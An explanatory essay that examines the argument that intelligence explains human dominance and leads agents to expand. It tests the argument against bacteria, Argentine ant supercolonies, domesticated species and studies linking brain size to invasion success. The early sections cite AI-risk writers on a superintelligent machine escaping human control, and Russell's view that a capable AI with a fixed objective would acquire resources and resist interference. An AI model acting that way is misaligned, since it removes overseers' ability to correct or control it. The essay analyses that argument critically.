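# Does intelligence explain human expansion, and does intelligence drive expansion?

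## What does it mean to say that intelligence made humans dominant?

Humans live on almost all of the planet's land, and the usual explanation is their intelligence. They are weaker than gorillas and slower than lions, and they have no claws or venom, but on this view their ability to think made them dominant. Writers on artificial intelligence use the same explanation to argue that if intelligence put humans above all other species, a more intelligent machine might end up above humans.

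This mixes a historical question (did intelligence cause the human expansion?) with a general one (does intelligence, wherever it occurs, lead whoever has it to expand?). A popular argument runs through both. In premises it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans have expanded across the Earth, and dominate it, as no other animal does.
2. What sets humans apart from other animals is their intelligence.
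3. So greater intelligence brings greater power.
4. And intelligent agents will tend to expand.

The list is a reconstruction. Authors who rely on the argument usually state two or three of its premises at a time, and they mean different things by the main terms.

A small example helps separate the meanings. Some people live on a coast within sight of an island. One day a boat crosses, and a few centuries later people live all over the island. Somebody could build the boat, somebody had inherited the design, somebody wanted to go, and somebody's descendants filled the island. These may well be four different people, and intelligence explains what some of them contributed much better than what others did.

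### Who uses the argument, and for what

Eliezer Yudkowsky vividly presents the claim that intelligence made humans dominant in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He begins five million years ago, among predators with teeth and claws and prey with shells, horns and poisons. Every defence meets a new attack. Each species keeps to its own niche, the set of conditions and resources in which it can maintain itself, and none seems about to win. Then come the "Squishy Things", which have no armour, claws or venom. An observer would have had good reason to dismiss them, because they have no steel to cut stone, their bodies cannot get hot enough to melt metal, and they should need at least ten million years to evolve the ability to fly across a continent. Yet they go on to build fighter jets and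 nuclear weapons and to walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky answers the objection that an AI could do nothing interesting over the Internet unless a programmer built it a robot body. He replies that early humans had no steel or money either, and got both by thinking. He uses the Moon landing as an example because no single bodily adaptation could explain it, and he adds that the same "trick" cured smallpox, built airplanes, cultivated wheat and tamed fire. His case for the power of intelligence therefore rests on the variety of things people have done, and hardly at all on how many people there are or how much land they hold.

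In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes a chain of causes that starts with upright posture, opposable thumbs and, "crucially", some fairly minor changes in the size and organisation of the brain. These led to a great leap in cognitive ability, so that humans could think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over the generations far better than any other species. Better technology followed, and with it people migrated far from the rainforest and the savanna. After they adopted agriculture, populations grew larger and denser. More people had more ideas, ideas spread more easily, some individuals could specialise, and growth sped up again. According to Bostrom, human productive capacity in early prehistory took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took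 two centuries, and the world economy now adds that much every ninety minutes. He puts little weight on extrapolating the pattern, but uses it to introduce the book's subject, machines that outthink people. The publisher's blurb, carried on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page, states more bluntly that humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, and that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas.

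In his book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell named the "gorilla problem" after those gorillas. The problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines of substantially greater intelligence. In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we" allow them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that humans have power over other species, and over the world at large, because of their intelligence, that they are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that they will therefore have to find a way to stay in charge, permanently, of things far more powerful than they are.

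The comparison is now common. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Campanella (2024) writes of AI ending an "intellectual monopoly that has sustained human supremacy for thousands of years." A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, describes Yudkowsky using the chimpanzee version against the AI researcher François Chollet. In this version, humans are a bit like chimps but substantially smarter, and humans control the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzee life. The post calls the analogy "pretty compelling" before starting to question it.

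### Three things that go by the name of intelligence

Individual intelligence is the ability of one mind to solve new problems, learn and plan, as when someone works out how to make a log float upright. Six people building a boat together can divide the work, argue about the hull and correct one another's mistakes, and so solve a problem that perhaps none of them could have solved alone. If they build the boat the way their grandparents did, they are drawing on cumulative culture, the knowledge, tools and practices that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent.

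Most statements of the argument don't keep these meanings separate. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom defines intelligence broadly, to include creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts. He distinguishes collective intelligence, which a society can raise through norms of debate, peer review, patents and better communication, or by having more people. But he credits brains with both the social organisation and the accumulated advances behind modern civilisation. Yudkowsky argues similarly when he mocks people who contrast charisma or guns with intelligence, since charisma comes from the brain and guns had to be invented.

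This usage is defensible, since earlier minds did come up with the boat design that later people inherited. But it changes the explanation. The crossing now depends on generations of boatbuilders and on everyone who taught and copied them, and we can't infer from it what one clever newcomer could do on that beach with no one to learn from. That matters for the inference to machines, and also for deciding what to compare between humans and apes.

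*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none. There is clearly a real difference between the species, but the tally cannot separate the contribution of a laureate's brain from that of her teachers, colleagues, laboratory and two centuries of earlier chemistry.

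*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that more or less the same genes that let human brains chip handaxes later produced brains that invented agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that intelligence is a general capacity with some structure to it, unlike the abilities of a bee, which can build hives but not dams. But if the genes behind the brain barely changed between the handaxe and the reactor, then innate brainpower does not explain the difference between the two, and accumulated knowledge is an obvious candidate. Bostrom's history supports the same inference. He cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming society and every 6.3 years in industrial society. In Bostrom's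 account, neither jump required a new kind of brain. None of this settles whether accumulated knowledge is itself just an indirect product of intelligence.

Writers also disagree about which mental difference matters. Campanella argues that complex language, and with it the ability to create symbols and tell stories, separates humans from other highly intelligent species such as octopuses. Humans don't do best on every mental test, however. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that "smarter than a chimpanzee" would then mean nothing either. His reply counts against Kelly's strong claim but doesn't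 settle which dimensions of intelligence made humans dominant.

Instead of listing faculties, Russell's *Human Compatible* defines humans as intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". *If We Succeed* defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. Together, these definitions make it nearly true by definition that greater intelligence brings greater power, though a well-made plan still achieves little for someone who has no timber. The closer the two definitions are, the less the premise explains. If the evidence that the islanders were intelligent is that they got what they wanted, their intelligence cannot explain why they got it. The narrower sense of intelligence is more useful for a historical test, because one can assess how well a mind solves new problems without first looking at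 who ended up with the island.

### Four ways to succeed

The premise that humans have expanded and dominate makes two claims. Expansion is growth in a population's numbers, the area it occupies or the resources it uses. Dominance is one group's power to decide what happens to others and to their surroundings, which is different from being numerous or widespread.

With persistence added, there are at least four measures of dominance, and they can easily give different results on the island. The settlers may hold every bay, so they do well on area. Rats that came on the same boat may outnumber them twenty to one, though the settlers might still have the greater biomass (the total weight of living matter). The settlers also have the most control, because they decide which trees stand and which birds survive. But after three hundred years they may all be gone while the rats remain, in which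 case the rats do better on persistence.

The evidence that would count against an author's claim depends on which measure of dominance he has in mind. Bostrom's figures concern economic output and the number of people it can support. Russell's gorilla problem is entirely about control. His point would stand even if gorillas outnumbered people, as long as people had the guns and chainsaws. Yudkowsky's Moon landing fits none of the four measures. Nobody lives on the Moon, so the landing added nothing to human numbers, permanently occupied area or descendants. It is evidence of what people are able to do, which is close to power in Russell's sense. So the fact that bacteria are everywhere and have no brains is a strong argument against intelligence as the explanation of spread and numbers, but a much weaker one against intelligence as the explanation of control.

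### What kind of cause

"Intelligence made humans dominant" can also express several causal claims of very different strength.

Saying that intelligence made humans dominant might mean that intelligence was necessary for reaching new places. That is easy to refute for islands in general, because a lizard can reach one on a drifting tree, but it is far more plausible for the Moon. The claim therefore has to specify what intelligence was necessary for, which people tend to leave out.

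It might mean that intelligence was sufficient, so that any population clever enough would have crossed the sea. A single intelligent population that stayed home would refute this, perhaps because it had no suitable trees for boats or because the fishing was good where it was. Hardly anyone defends sufficiency when asked directly, but people who go from "more intelligent" to "more powerful" without mentioning resources such as timber seem to assume it.

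A more modest reading is that intelligence made human dominance more likely. Among a hundred coastal populations, for example, the better problem solvers would reach an island more often. Testing this claim requires many cases, because a single success or failure is only weak evidence.

To say that intelligence set humans apart is to claim that it is the difference between humans and apes. This is hard to check, because showing that one factor made the difference ideally requires two cases that are otherwise alike, and humans and chimpanzees differ in other ways too. Bostrom's own list puts posture and thumbs before the brain, and his word "crucially" is a judgement about their relative weight. Only one species has reached the Moon, so nobody can repeat the comparison. The explanation also depends on which cases are compared. Intelligence is an excellent explanation for why people crossed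 to the island and chimpanzees did not. But if one village crossed and the next one along the coast did not, the reason may be a better harbour or a quarrel over land.

In *Science AMA series*, a public question-and-answer session, Bostrom says humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first rather than because they were best adapted to it. On this view, starting a technological civilisation requires a threshold level of intelligence, and the first species to reach it takes the niche. That does not by itself support the claim that more intelligence brings more power, which requires the returns to intelligence to continue above the threshold. Bostrom believes they do, and in the 2009 essay he calls human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the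 development of civilisation, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Means and motive

Everything so far concerns the means that made the crossing possible, not the motive for undertaking it. The distinction is at least as old as Aristotle, whom Russell quotes: "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". Russell likewise defines intelligence by how well actions serve an objective, whatever that objective is. By that definition, a brilliant hermit who wants one small hut and gets it is as successful as a conqueror.

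The last premise, that intelligent agents tend to expand, therefore cannot come from the definition alone. It also needs a reason why an agent able to expand would want to. Russell's reason is that resources are useful for almost any purpose, so an agent will want them as a subgoal whatever else it is after. This is the idea behind the thesis of instrumental convergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources and to defend itself against interference. This kind of expansion is growth in resources used, which need not involve more territory or more copies of the agent.

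Someone can have the intelligence to build a boat without wanting to leave. The best boatbuilder may want to stay, while the person who wants to leave may be a younger son with no land and no skill at carpentry, or someone the chief has told to go. Intelligence can contribute to a motive when someone works out that the island has seals, but they were already hungry for seals.

Suppose twenty settlers crossed to an island only to get away from a feud, and their numbers doubled every generation. After ten generations, about twenty thousand people would live on the island, though none of them had aimed to fill it. If the children of restless families took after their parents and founded more settlements than the children of contented families, restlessness would also become more common. That would be selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common, whether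 or not anyone intends it.

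## How have bacteria and ants spread so widely without intelligence?

The settlers who fled a feud filled their island because they had children and some of the children moved along the coast. Anything alive can spread in the same way. A population spreads when births outnumber deaths and some of the young end up beyond the area where their parents lived. Biologists call this movement dispersal, and it can take no effort. Wind can carry a dandelion seed, and a bacterium can ride on a grain of dust. Bacteria have no brains or nerve cells, and they have been reproducing and dispersing for more than three billion years.

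### Doubling every twenty minutes

Bacteria reproduce by dividing in two. In warm broth with plenty of food, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can divide about every twenty minutes, or 72 times a day. If nothing stopped it, a single cell would have 2^72 (about 4.7 × 10^21) descendants after a day. A bacterial cell weighs roughly a picogram (a trillionth of a gram), so the descendants would weigh about 4,700 tonnes after one day and about as much as the Earth twenty hours later.

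This is exponential growth, in which the number added in each interval is proportional to the number already there. The equation is dN/dt = rN, where N is the number of individuals and r is the birth rate per individual minus the death rate per individual. Doubling every twenty minutes corresponds to an r of about 2.1 per hour.

Bacteria in a flask never reach 4,700 tonnes because they run out of food first. Ecologists include this limit by writing dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the population that the available resources can support. While N is small, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, growth slows to zero. The growth rate r therefore determines how quickly the population approaches K.

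Most of the world's bacteria reproduce far more slowly than those in the flask. *Physical and chemical controls on habitats for life in the deep subsurface* describes starvation as the norm for microbes far below ground and estimates that their generation times are probably in the thousands of years. Bacteria can reach the twenty-minute rate when they gain access to a new supply of food, and they need only brief access to use it up.

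### The speed of a spreading population

In 1937 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out how fast an advantageous gene would spread through a population living along a line, such as a shore. Ecologists later used the same equation for the spread of whole populations:

∂n/∂t = rn(1 − n/K) + D ∂²n/∂x²

Here n is the density of the population at position x, and K is now the greatest density the place can support. The first term on the right is the limited growth just described. The second describes random movement, which on balance takes individuals from crowded places to emptier ones. D measures how much they move, in units of area per unit of time. In two dimensions, it is the average squared distance between where an individual is born and where it reproduces, divided by four times the length of a generation.

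The equation gives a front that advances at a steady speed. At its leading edge the population is so thin that crowding hardly matters, which leaves only growth and movement. Suppose the density there falls off with distance as e^(−λx), so that a large λ means a steep front, and suppose the front keeps its shape as it moves. Putting this into the equation gives a speed of r/λ + Dλ. That sum is smallest when λ = √(r/D), and a population that starts from a single patch settles down to this smallest speed:

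v = 2√(rD)

If a population grows by 3 per cent a year where there is room (r = 0.03 a year) and has a D of 15 km² a year, its front moves at 2√(0.03 × 15), or about 1.3 km a year, and crosses 3,000 km in about 2,200 years. With generations of 25 years, this D means that people typically settle about 39 km from where they were born. Nobody has to travel far or know that there is a front. Because of the square root, spreading twice as fast would take four times the growth rate or four times the D.

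Intelligence can change the terms in the equation, but it isn't one of them. Better food storage raises r, and boats raise D. Warm clothing can let a population grow where it would otherwise shrink, so that a stalled front starts moving again. Thicker fur would have the same effect in the equation, so the speed of a population's spread doesn't by itself show whether intelligence contributed to it.

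The formula also assumes that long jumps are rare. *Spatial heterogeneities of human-mediated dispersal vectors accelerate the range expansion of invaders*, a study of how invasive species spread, explains that the speed stays finite if the chance of a move falls at least exponentially with distance. If long jumps are more common than that, the spread generally has no steady speed, and new populations appear scattered over the whole region.

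### How much of life is bacteria

Bacteria far outnumber and outweigh people. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of each major group of organisms. They measured mass as carbon because total weight depends heavily on water content. For microbes, researchers usually count the cells in samples of water, soil or rock, then relate these counts to a variable known worldwide, such as depth or temperature, to estimate the counts in unsampled places. They multiply the total number of cells by an average carbon content per cell. Where independent estimates existed, Bar-On and his co-authors generally took their geometric mean.

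"The Biomass Distribution on Earth" (2018) estimates that all life contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Bacteria account for about 70 billion tonnes and humans for about 0.06 billion, a ratio of more than a thousand to one. Plants, which also lack brains, account for about 450 billion.

Bar-On and colleagues give the figure for bacteria a tenfold uncertainty in either direction, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 700 gigatonnes. About 90 per cent of the estimated mass lies deep underground or under the sea floor, where samples are scarce. *Size and Carbon Content of Sub-seafloor Microbial Cells at Landsort Deep*, a study of Baltic Sea sediment, describes how much such estimates can change. The first global extrapolation gave the deep biosphere a third to a half of all living carbon. A later team included the nutrient-poor middle of the oceans, where cells are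 sparse, and cut the share under the sea floor to between 0.18 and 3.6 per cent.

The estimate for the continents fell too. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (Magnabosco et al., 2018) puts the world's bacteria and archaea (another large group of single-celled organisms) at a combined 23 to 31 gigatonnes, down from about 77 in the earlier census. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* attributes the gap to different methods and extrapolations. Even 23 gigatonnes is almost four hundred times the human figure, so these revisions are far too small to reverse the comparison.

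Bacteria also live in many places where people don't. They live throughout the ocean, which covers 71 per cent of the Earth's surface and has almost no permanent human residents. They also live in near-boiling springs, in cracks in rock far below the continents and under ice sheets. According to *Life in deep Earth totals 15 to 23 billion tons of carbon* (2018), a research announcement about Magnabosco's work and related studies, the rock under the continents alone holds 2 to 6 × 10^29 microbial cells. Bacteria live in us too, so they have settled wherever people have. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70 kg man carries about 38 trillion bacteria, slightly more than his own 30 trillion cells, though the bacteria weigh only 0.2 kg.

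### A planet changed without a plan

Bacteria have also changed the planet more than any human project has. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, take hydrogen from water and release oxygen as waste. For a long time, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes absorbed most of this oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air, which had held almost none. It was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It also helped form the ozone layer, and animals came to depend on oxygen much later. Some geologists think the oxygen also set off a severe ice age by destroying methane that had kept the planet warm.

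Cyanobacteria would have a better claim to dominance than humans if the only measure were effect on other organisms, but they made no decisions. They could not have learned that their oxygen was killing nearby organisms and then released less of it. In the 1980s, by contrast, researchers found that industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

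Much of the human impact on other species, however, seems unplanned, more like the bacteria's release of oxygen than like the ozone treaty. Bar-On and colleagues roughly estimate that, since prehuman times, the mass of wild land mammals has fallen about sevenfold and the mass of plants has halved. Farmers chose to clear particular fields and hunters chose to kill particular animals, but nobody planned the global declines. People do have some control over the planet, but treating all their effects on it as evidence of control overstates how much they have.

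### Ants that crossed oceans

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, comes from the river valleys of the Paraná basin in South America but now lives on every continent except Antarctica. *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* (Angulo, Guénard and colleagues, 2024) reports records of the ant outside its native range in 59 countries, with outdoor populations in 40.

The Argentine ant spreads slowly on its own. Its queens make no mating flights, so new colonies form by budding, in which a group of ants walks a short way from the old nest and starts another. In *Patterns of spread in biological invasions dominated by long-distance jump dispersal* (2001), Suarez and colleagues reconstructed the ant's invasion from museum records, published reports and their own surveys. Budding colonies advanced at most about 150 metres a year on average, while long jumps, mostly with human help, covered a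 thousand times that distance. The ant had reached Europe by about 1890, so budding alone would have spread it about 17 km by 2000. That year, researchers collected it along 6,000 km of coast.

In South America, these ants usually fight workers from other nests. *Evolution of supercolonies* (Giraud, Pedersen and Keller, 2002) tested whether they do the same in southern Europe, using ants from 33 places along 6,000 km between Italy and the Atlantic coast of Spain. Two workers at a time were put in a small vial for ten minutes, and their behaviour was scored from 0 (ignoring each other) to 5 (a prolonged fight). The ants fell into two groups. Workers from the same group never fought, even if their nests were thousands of kilometres apart, while 98 per cent of the meetings between the groups ended in a death. The larger group lived along the whole 6,000 km, and the smaller at three sites in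 eastern Spain. The pattern held eighteen months later, when every worker tested had hatched in the laboratory, which suggests that the ants recognise one another by inherited cues.

Such a group is a supercolony. Beyond Europe, the largest one spans 1,000 km of California, where it may contain a trillion ants, and 2,800 km of Australia (Moffett, 2019). *The global expansion of a single ant supercolony* found that workers from the main colonies in North America, Europe, Asia, Hawaii, New Zealand and Australia accepted one another as nestmates when brought together, but attacked ants from South Africa and from smaller colonies in Hawaii and California. The study calls the main colonies, taken together, the most populous known animal society.

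Humans would need treaties and extensive communication to cooperate on this scale, but Giraud and colleagues explain the ants' cooperation by selection. Where nests are dense, ants from different colonies meet often. Colonies that share the most common recognition cues fight less and raise more workers, so the rare cues disappear. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The intercontinental study suggests that the main colonies descend from a single ancestral colony, in which case their shared cues may be older than the European invasion. Neither explanation requires ants to understand the benefits of peace.

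The Argentine ant also needs moisture and can't survive much above 38–40°C. Angulo and colleagues report that its range in northern California shrank after four years of extreme drought. It displaces most native ants in many places, but some native species resist it, and in the United States the Asian needle ant may displace it. Some of its supercolonies also do better than others. In *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile*, Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) compared four in Japan and found that success was associated with the range of foods a colony eats.

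The Argentine ant supercolony's collective intelligence, if it has any, doesn't explain its spread. Ants have brains, and Argentine ants are a standard laboratory animal for research on collective decisions, but the ants in the Paraná valleys belong to the same species and stayed where they were until ships carried them away in cargo. Because people designed and sailed those ships, the ant shows that a species can cross an ocean without being intelligent itself, but not that it could have done so in a world without intelligence. Bacteria are better evidence that organisms can spread widely in such a world, because they were living all over the world long before there was anyone to carry them.

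### Wheat and chickens

Domesticated species depend on people even more. Wild wheat drops its ripe grains on the ground. Early farmers in the Near East gathered more of the grains that stayed on the stalk and sowed some of them, so plants that kept their grains became more common. The farmers need not have intended this change, which left wheat almost unable to disperse without them. People now sow it on more than two million square kilometres. In Fisher's equation, farmers supply wheat's dispersal (D), and by weeding and watering they also raise its growth rate (r) and carrying capacity (K).

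The chicken descends from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of southern Asia. More than twenty billion chickens are alive at any time, well over two for every person. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that domestic poultry, mostly chickens, contain more than twice as much carbon as all wild birds. Chickens spread because people like eggs and meat, and people decide where the birds live, whether they breed and when they die. In most places, chickens would decline quickly if people stopped wanting them.

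### Bacteria on the Moon

The Moon landing, Yudkowsky's favourite example of what intelligence can do, also took bacteria to the Moon. At 38 trillion bacteria per person, the first two people on the Moon carried about 76 trillion. The Apollo crews also left bags of their waste on the surface, which were full of bacteria when the crews sealed them. Nobody has gone back to check whether any survived.

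For a time, bacteria seemed to have survived on the Moon. In 1969 the Apollo 12 astronauts brought home a camera from Surveyor 3, an unmanned lander that had spent two and a half years there. Researchers grew a common mouth bacterium, *Streptococcus mitis*, from foam inside the camera, and many people concluded that it had survived since launch. That remains unproven, and later reviewers thought it more likely that someone had contaminated the foam in the laboratory, where staff had handled the camera with bare arms and imperfect precautions.

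Any bacteria on the Moon got there because people carried them, whereas the astronauts chose to go and came back. The bacteria are dormant at best, because the surface has no liquid water and they can't divide without it. Without growth, Fisher's formula gives a spreading speed of zero, no matter how many bacteria the astronauts left.

### Comparing the winners

The table compares humans with bacteria, ants and chickens. The biomass figures for humans, bacteria and poultry come from Bar-On and colleagues. The ant figures come from *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022), which combined counts from all continents. The ant figures cover every ant species, not just the Argentine ant.

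| | Area | Numbers | Biomass (gigatonnes of carbon) | Control over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Almost all land | About 8 billion | 0.06 | Extensive: people clear forests, breed animals and protect or kill wild species |
| Bacteria | Land, sea, deep rock and the bodies of other organisms | More than 10^29 cells | About 70; later work gives 23–31 with archaea included | None by choice, despite very large effects |
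| Ants (all species) | Every continent except Antarctica | About 20 quadrillion | 0.012 | Local: they drive out rivals and tend aphids |
| Chickens | Wherever people keep them | More than 20 billion | Almost 0.005 | Almost none |

Humans come first only in the last column.

### What the counterexample refutes

Bacteria are a clear counterexample to the claim that expansion requires intelligence, whether one measures area, numbers or biomass. They also weaken an inference people make without noticing, that because humans are everywhere, something exceptional must have driven them there. Reproduction and dispersal already push every population outwards, so we need to explain how a population got past the cold, the sea or the lack of food that would otherwise have stopped it.

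The spread of bacteria and ants without intelligence doesn't show that humans got past those barriers without it. Similarly, the lizard reached its island on a drifting tree, but that doesn't show that the settlers drifted there too. To find out how they crossed, we would have to look for evidence of their crossing, such as a boat. An outcome can have several possible causes, so we learn little about whether a cause was at work in one case by showing that it was absent in another. The counterexample therefore leaves open whether intelligence was necessary for the route that humans took, and whether it made their success more likely.

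A defender of the popular argument can also object that the comparison is unfair. Humans are one species, while bacteria are a whole domain, one of the broadest divisions of life, so comparing them is a bit like comparing the house sparrow with all vertebrates. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* (Louca, Mazel and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 1.7 billion gene sequences from 492 studies to estimate the number of kinds of bacteria and archaea.

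The objection is right about the totals, but single species can match humans on some measures. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that Antarctic krill, a single species of shrimp-like animal, contains about 0.05 gigatonnes of carbon, close to the human figure. *E. coli*, also a single species, lives in the guts of most people, so it is found nearly everywhere people live. One gut can hold more *E. coli* cells than there are people on Earth. Neither species needed intelligence to become so abundant, although *E. coli* owes much of its range to its hosts.

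The objection is much stronger when applied to how bacteria came to live in so many habitats, which they did largely by diversifying genetically. The bacteria in a near-boiling spring and those under an ice sheet belong to different lineages with different proteins, and neither could live in the other's habitat. Some species are versatile, such as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which lives in soil, water and human lungs, and bacteria can speed up adaptation by passing genes to one another. Still, bacteria needed billions of years of mutation and selection to fill their current range of habitats.

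People in Greenland, by contrast, differ very little genetically from people in the Sahara. They have some inherited adaptations to local conditions, but a baby from either place could grow up in the other with the right clothes, food and teachers. Humans occupied all these habitats without splitting into many species, and neither bacteria nor a heat-sensitive ant is a close parallel. Other mammals and birds would be a fairer comparison, because their bodies and ways of reproducing are more like ours and their brains vary in size.

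## Do animals with bigger brains spread more easily?

Biologists could test whether bigger brains help mammals and birds spread by releasing equal numbers of many species in unfamiliar places and checking decades later which had survived. They would not get permission for this, but people have been doing a less controlled version for centuries, releasing deer to hunt, songbirds to remind them of home and parrots they no longer wanted. Some releases left no descendants, but about sixty European starlings were released in New York in 1890, and starlings now live across most of North America.

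Ecologists treat these introductions as a natural experiment, meaning events that nobody designed as a test but that work somewhat like one. People carried the animals over the sea, so the species' own ability to travel hardly matters. Ecologists compare whether the released populations established themselves, meaning that they persisted in the new place. Records of failed introductions are essential, because ecologists can't tell from a list of today's widespread species whether those that failed to establish themselves had smaller brains.

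In *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) found that people tend to introduce mammals with large, frequent litters and long reproductive lives. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) found no such bias for brain size. Introduced mammals had about the same brain size for their weight as other mammals.

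### Why a bigger brain might help

A bird released on a strange island has to learn which berries to eat, where to shelter and which animals to flee. It may have only a few days to do this, while genetic adaptation takes generations. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, larger brains help animals cope with new or changing conditions through flexible behaviour, such as learning and innovation. This benefit has to outweigh considerable drawbacks, because brains use a lot of energy and large-brained young take a long time to raise.

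Brain size serves as a proxy for intelligence mainly because researchers can measure it in hundreds of species, whereas no one has a test that suits both a hedgehog and a deer. They adjust it for body size because bigger animals have bigger brains whether or not they are cleverer. The usual method is to fit a line through the data for many species:

log(brain mass) = a + b × log(body mass)

A species' relative brain size is its vertical distance from this line. Sol and his co-authors estimated b at about two-thirds for mammals, so an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain about four times as heavy. A species counts as large-brained if its brain is heavier than expected for its body weight.

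Relative brain size is a seriously flawed proxy for intelligence. A larger brain may give an animal sharper senses or better coordination, and total size doesn't show which parts are larger. Adjusting for body size may also be wrong. Sol and colleagues cite a comparison of non-human primates in which overall brain size predicted cognitive ability better than relative brain size did. But in their own data on introduced mammals, overall brain size had no detectable relation to success.

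### Birds, mammals, frogs and lizards

In 2005, the ecologist Daniel Sol and several colleagues published a worldwide study of 645 introductions of 195 bird species. They found that birds with larger brains relative to their body size established themselves more often. This result held after they controlled for introduction effort, since a species released in large numbers has a better chance whatever its brain size. They also controlled for ancestry, because related species, such as two species of crow, have similar brains and much else in common, so their successes are not independent evidence about brains. Finally, they controlled for geography, because some regions may be easier to invade.

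The bird study also used ornithologists' records of innovation, meaning birds eating a new food or using a new technique. House sparrows in New Zealand, for example, learned to open an automatic door by fluttering in front of its sensor. Innovative species did better after introduction, and the analysis suggested that larger brains helped by making birds more innovative. This is better evidence for the cognitive buffer than brain size alone because it connects success to the birds' behavior.

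The 2008 mammal study used about 440 introductions of 66 species, excluding any less than twenty years old. Roughly 77 per cent of the introductions succeeded. The table shows results from the full statistical model. Because the estimates are in different units, the last column gives each estimate divided by its standard error, which shows how clearly the effect differs from chance. A value above about 2 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

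| Factor in Sol and colleagues' mammal study | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of animals released | 0.97 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Relative brain size | 2.25 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| Number of habitats the species uses | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Offspring per year | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Release within the species' native region | −0.15 | 0.34 | −0.4 |

After the researchers dropped the factors that made little difference, the estimate for brain size was 1.94. Having twice the expected brain mass would therefore multiply a species' odds of success by about 1.8 if the logarithms are to base 10, or 3.8 if they are natural logarithms. That would raise the chance of success from the average of 77 per cent to about 86 or 93 per cent, respectively. This is a useful advantage, but the estimate is imprecise, and most introductions in the sample succeeded anyway.

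Frogs, lizards and snakes are a harder test for the hypothesis because they lack the elaborate forebrains that biologists associate with flexible behaviour in birds and mammals. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) analysed 561 introductions of 72 species of amphibians and reptiles. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often in six of the world's seven biogeographic realms (large regions with distinctive animals and plants), but less often in Australasia.

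The result of six out of seven is weaker than it sounds, because in three of the six realms the uncertainty around the estimated effect included zero. Indomalaysia and the Afrotropics had only one and two recorded failures respectively, so there was almost nothing to compare with the successes. Amiel and his co-authors suggest that food is scarce in Australasia, so an animal there may do better with a smaller brain that needs less energy. They reached this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs its own test. They also caution that intelligence may not be what helped elsewhere, since better senses and movement could produce the same correlation.

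### Fish, skinks, parrots and grouse

In 133 introductions of 17 fish species, the ecologist John Drake found no effect of relative brain size on whether the fish established themselves, as Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes. If larger brains helped all vertebrates settle in new places, the pattern should appear in fish. Fish that guard their eggs or bear live young were more likely to establish themselves, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*. With only 17 species, Drake could have missed a modest effect of brain size.

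In *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014) called brain size "only a rough guide to intelligence" and tested learning directly in two small Australian skinks. *Lampropholis delicata* has settled in Hawaii, New Zealand and Lord Howe Island. *L. guichenoti* has no established populations abroad, although inspectors have found both species in goods arriving in New Zealand. The researchers put sixteen lizards of each species through a Y-shaped maze once a day for fifteen days. Each lizard could find a cricket in the same arm every time.

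The non-invasive species reached the cricket sooner, but only because it spent less time frozen in place. Neither species got better at choosing the correct arm, so the experiment neither supports nor rules out the idea that the invader is more intelligent. A researcher who timed the lizards but ignored which way they turned could easily mistake boldness for intelligence.

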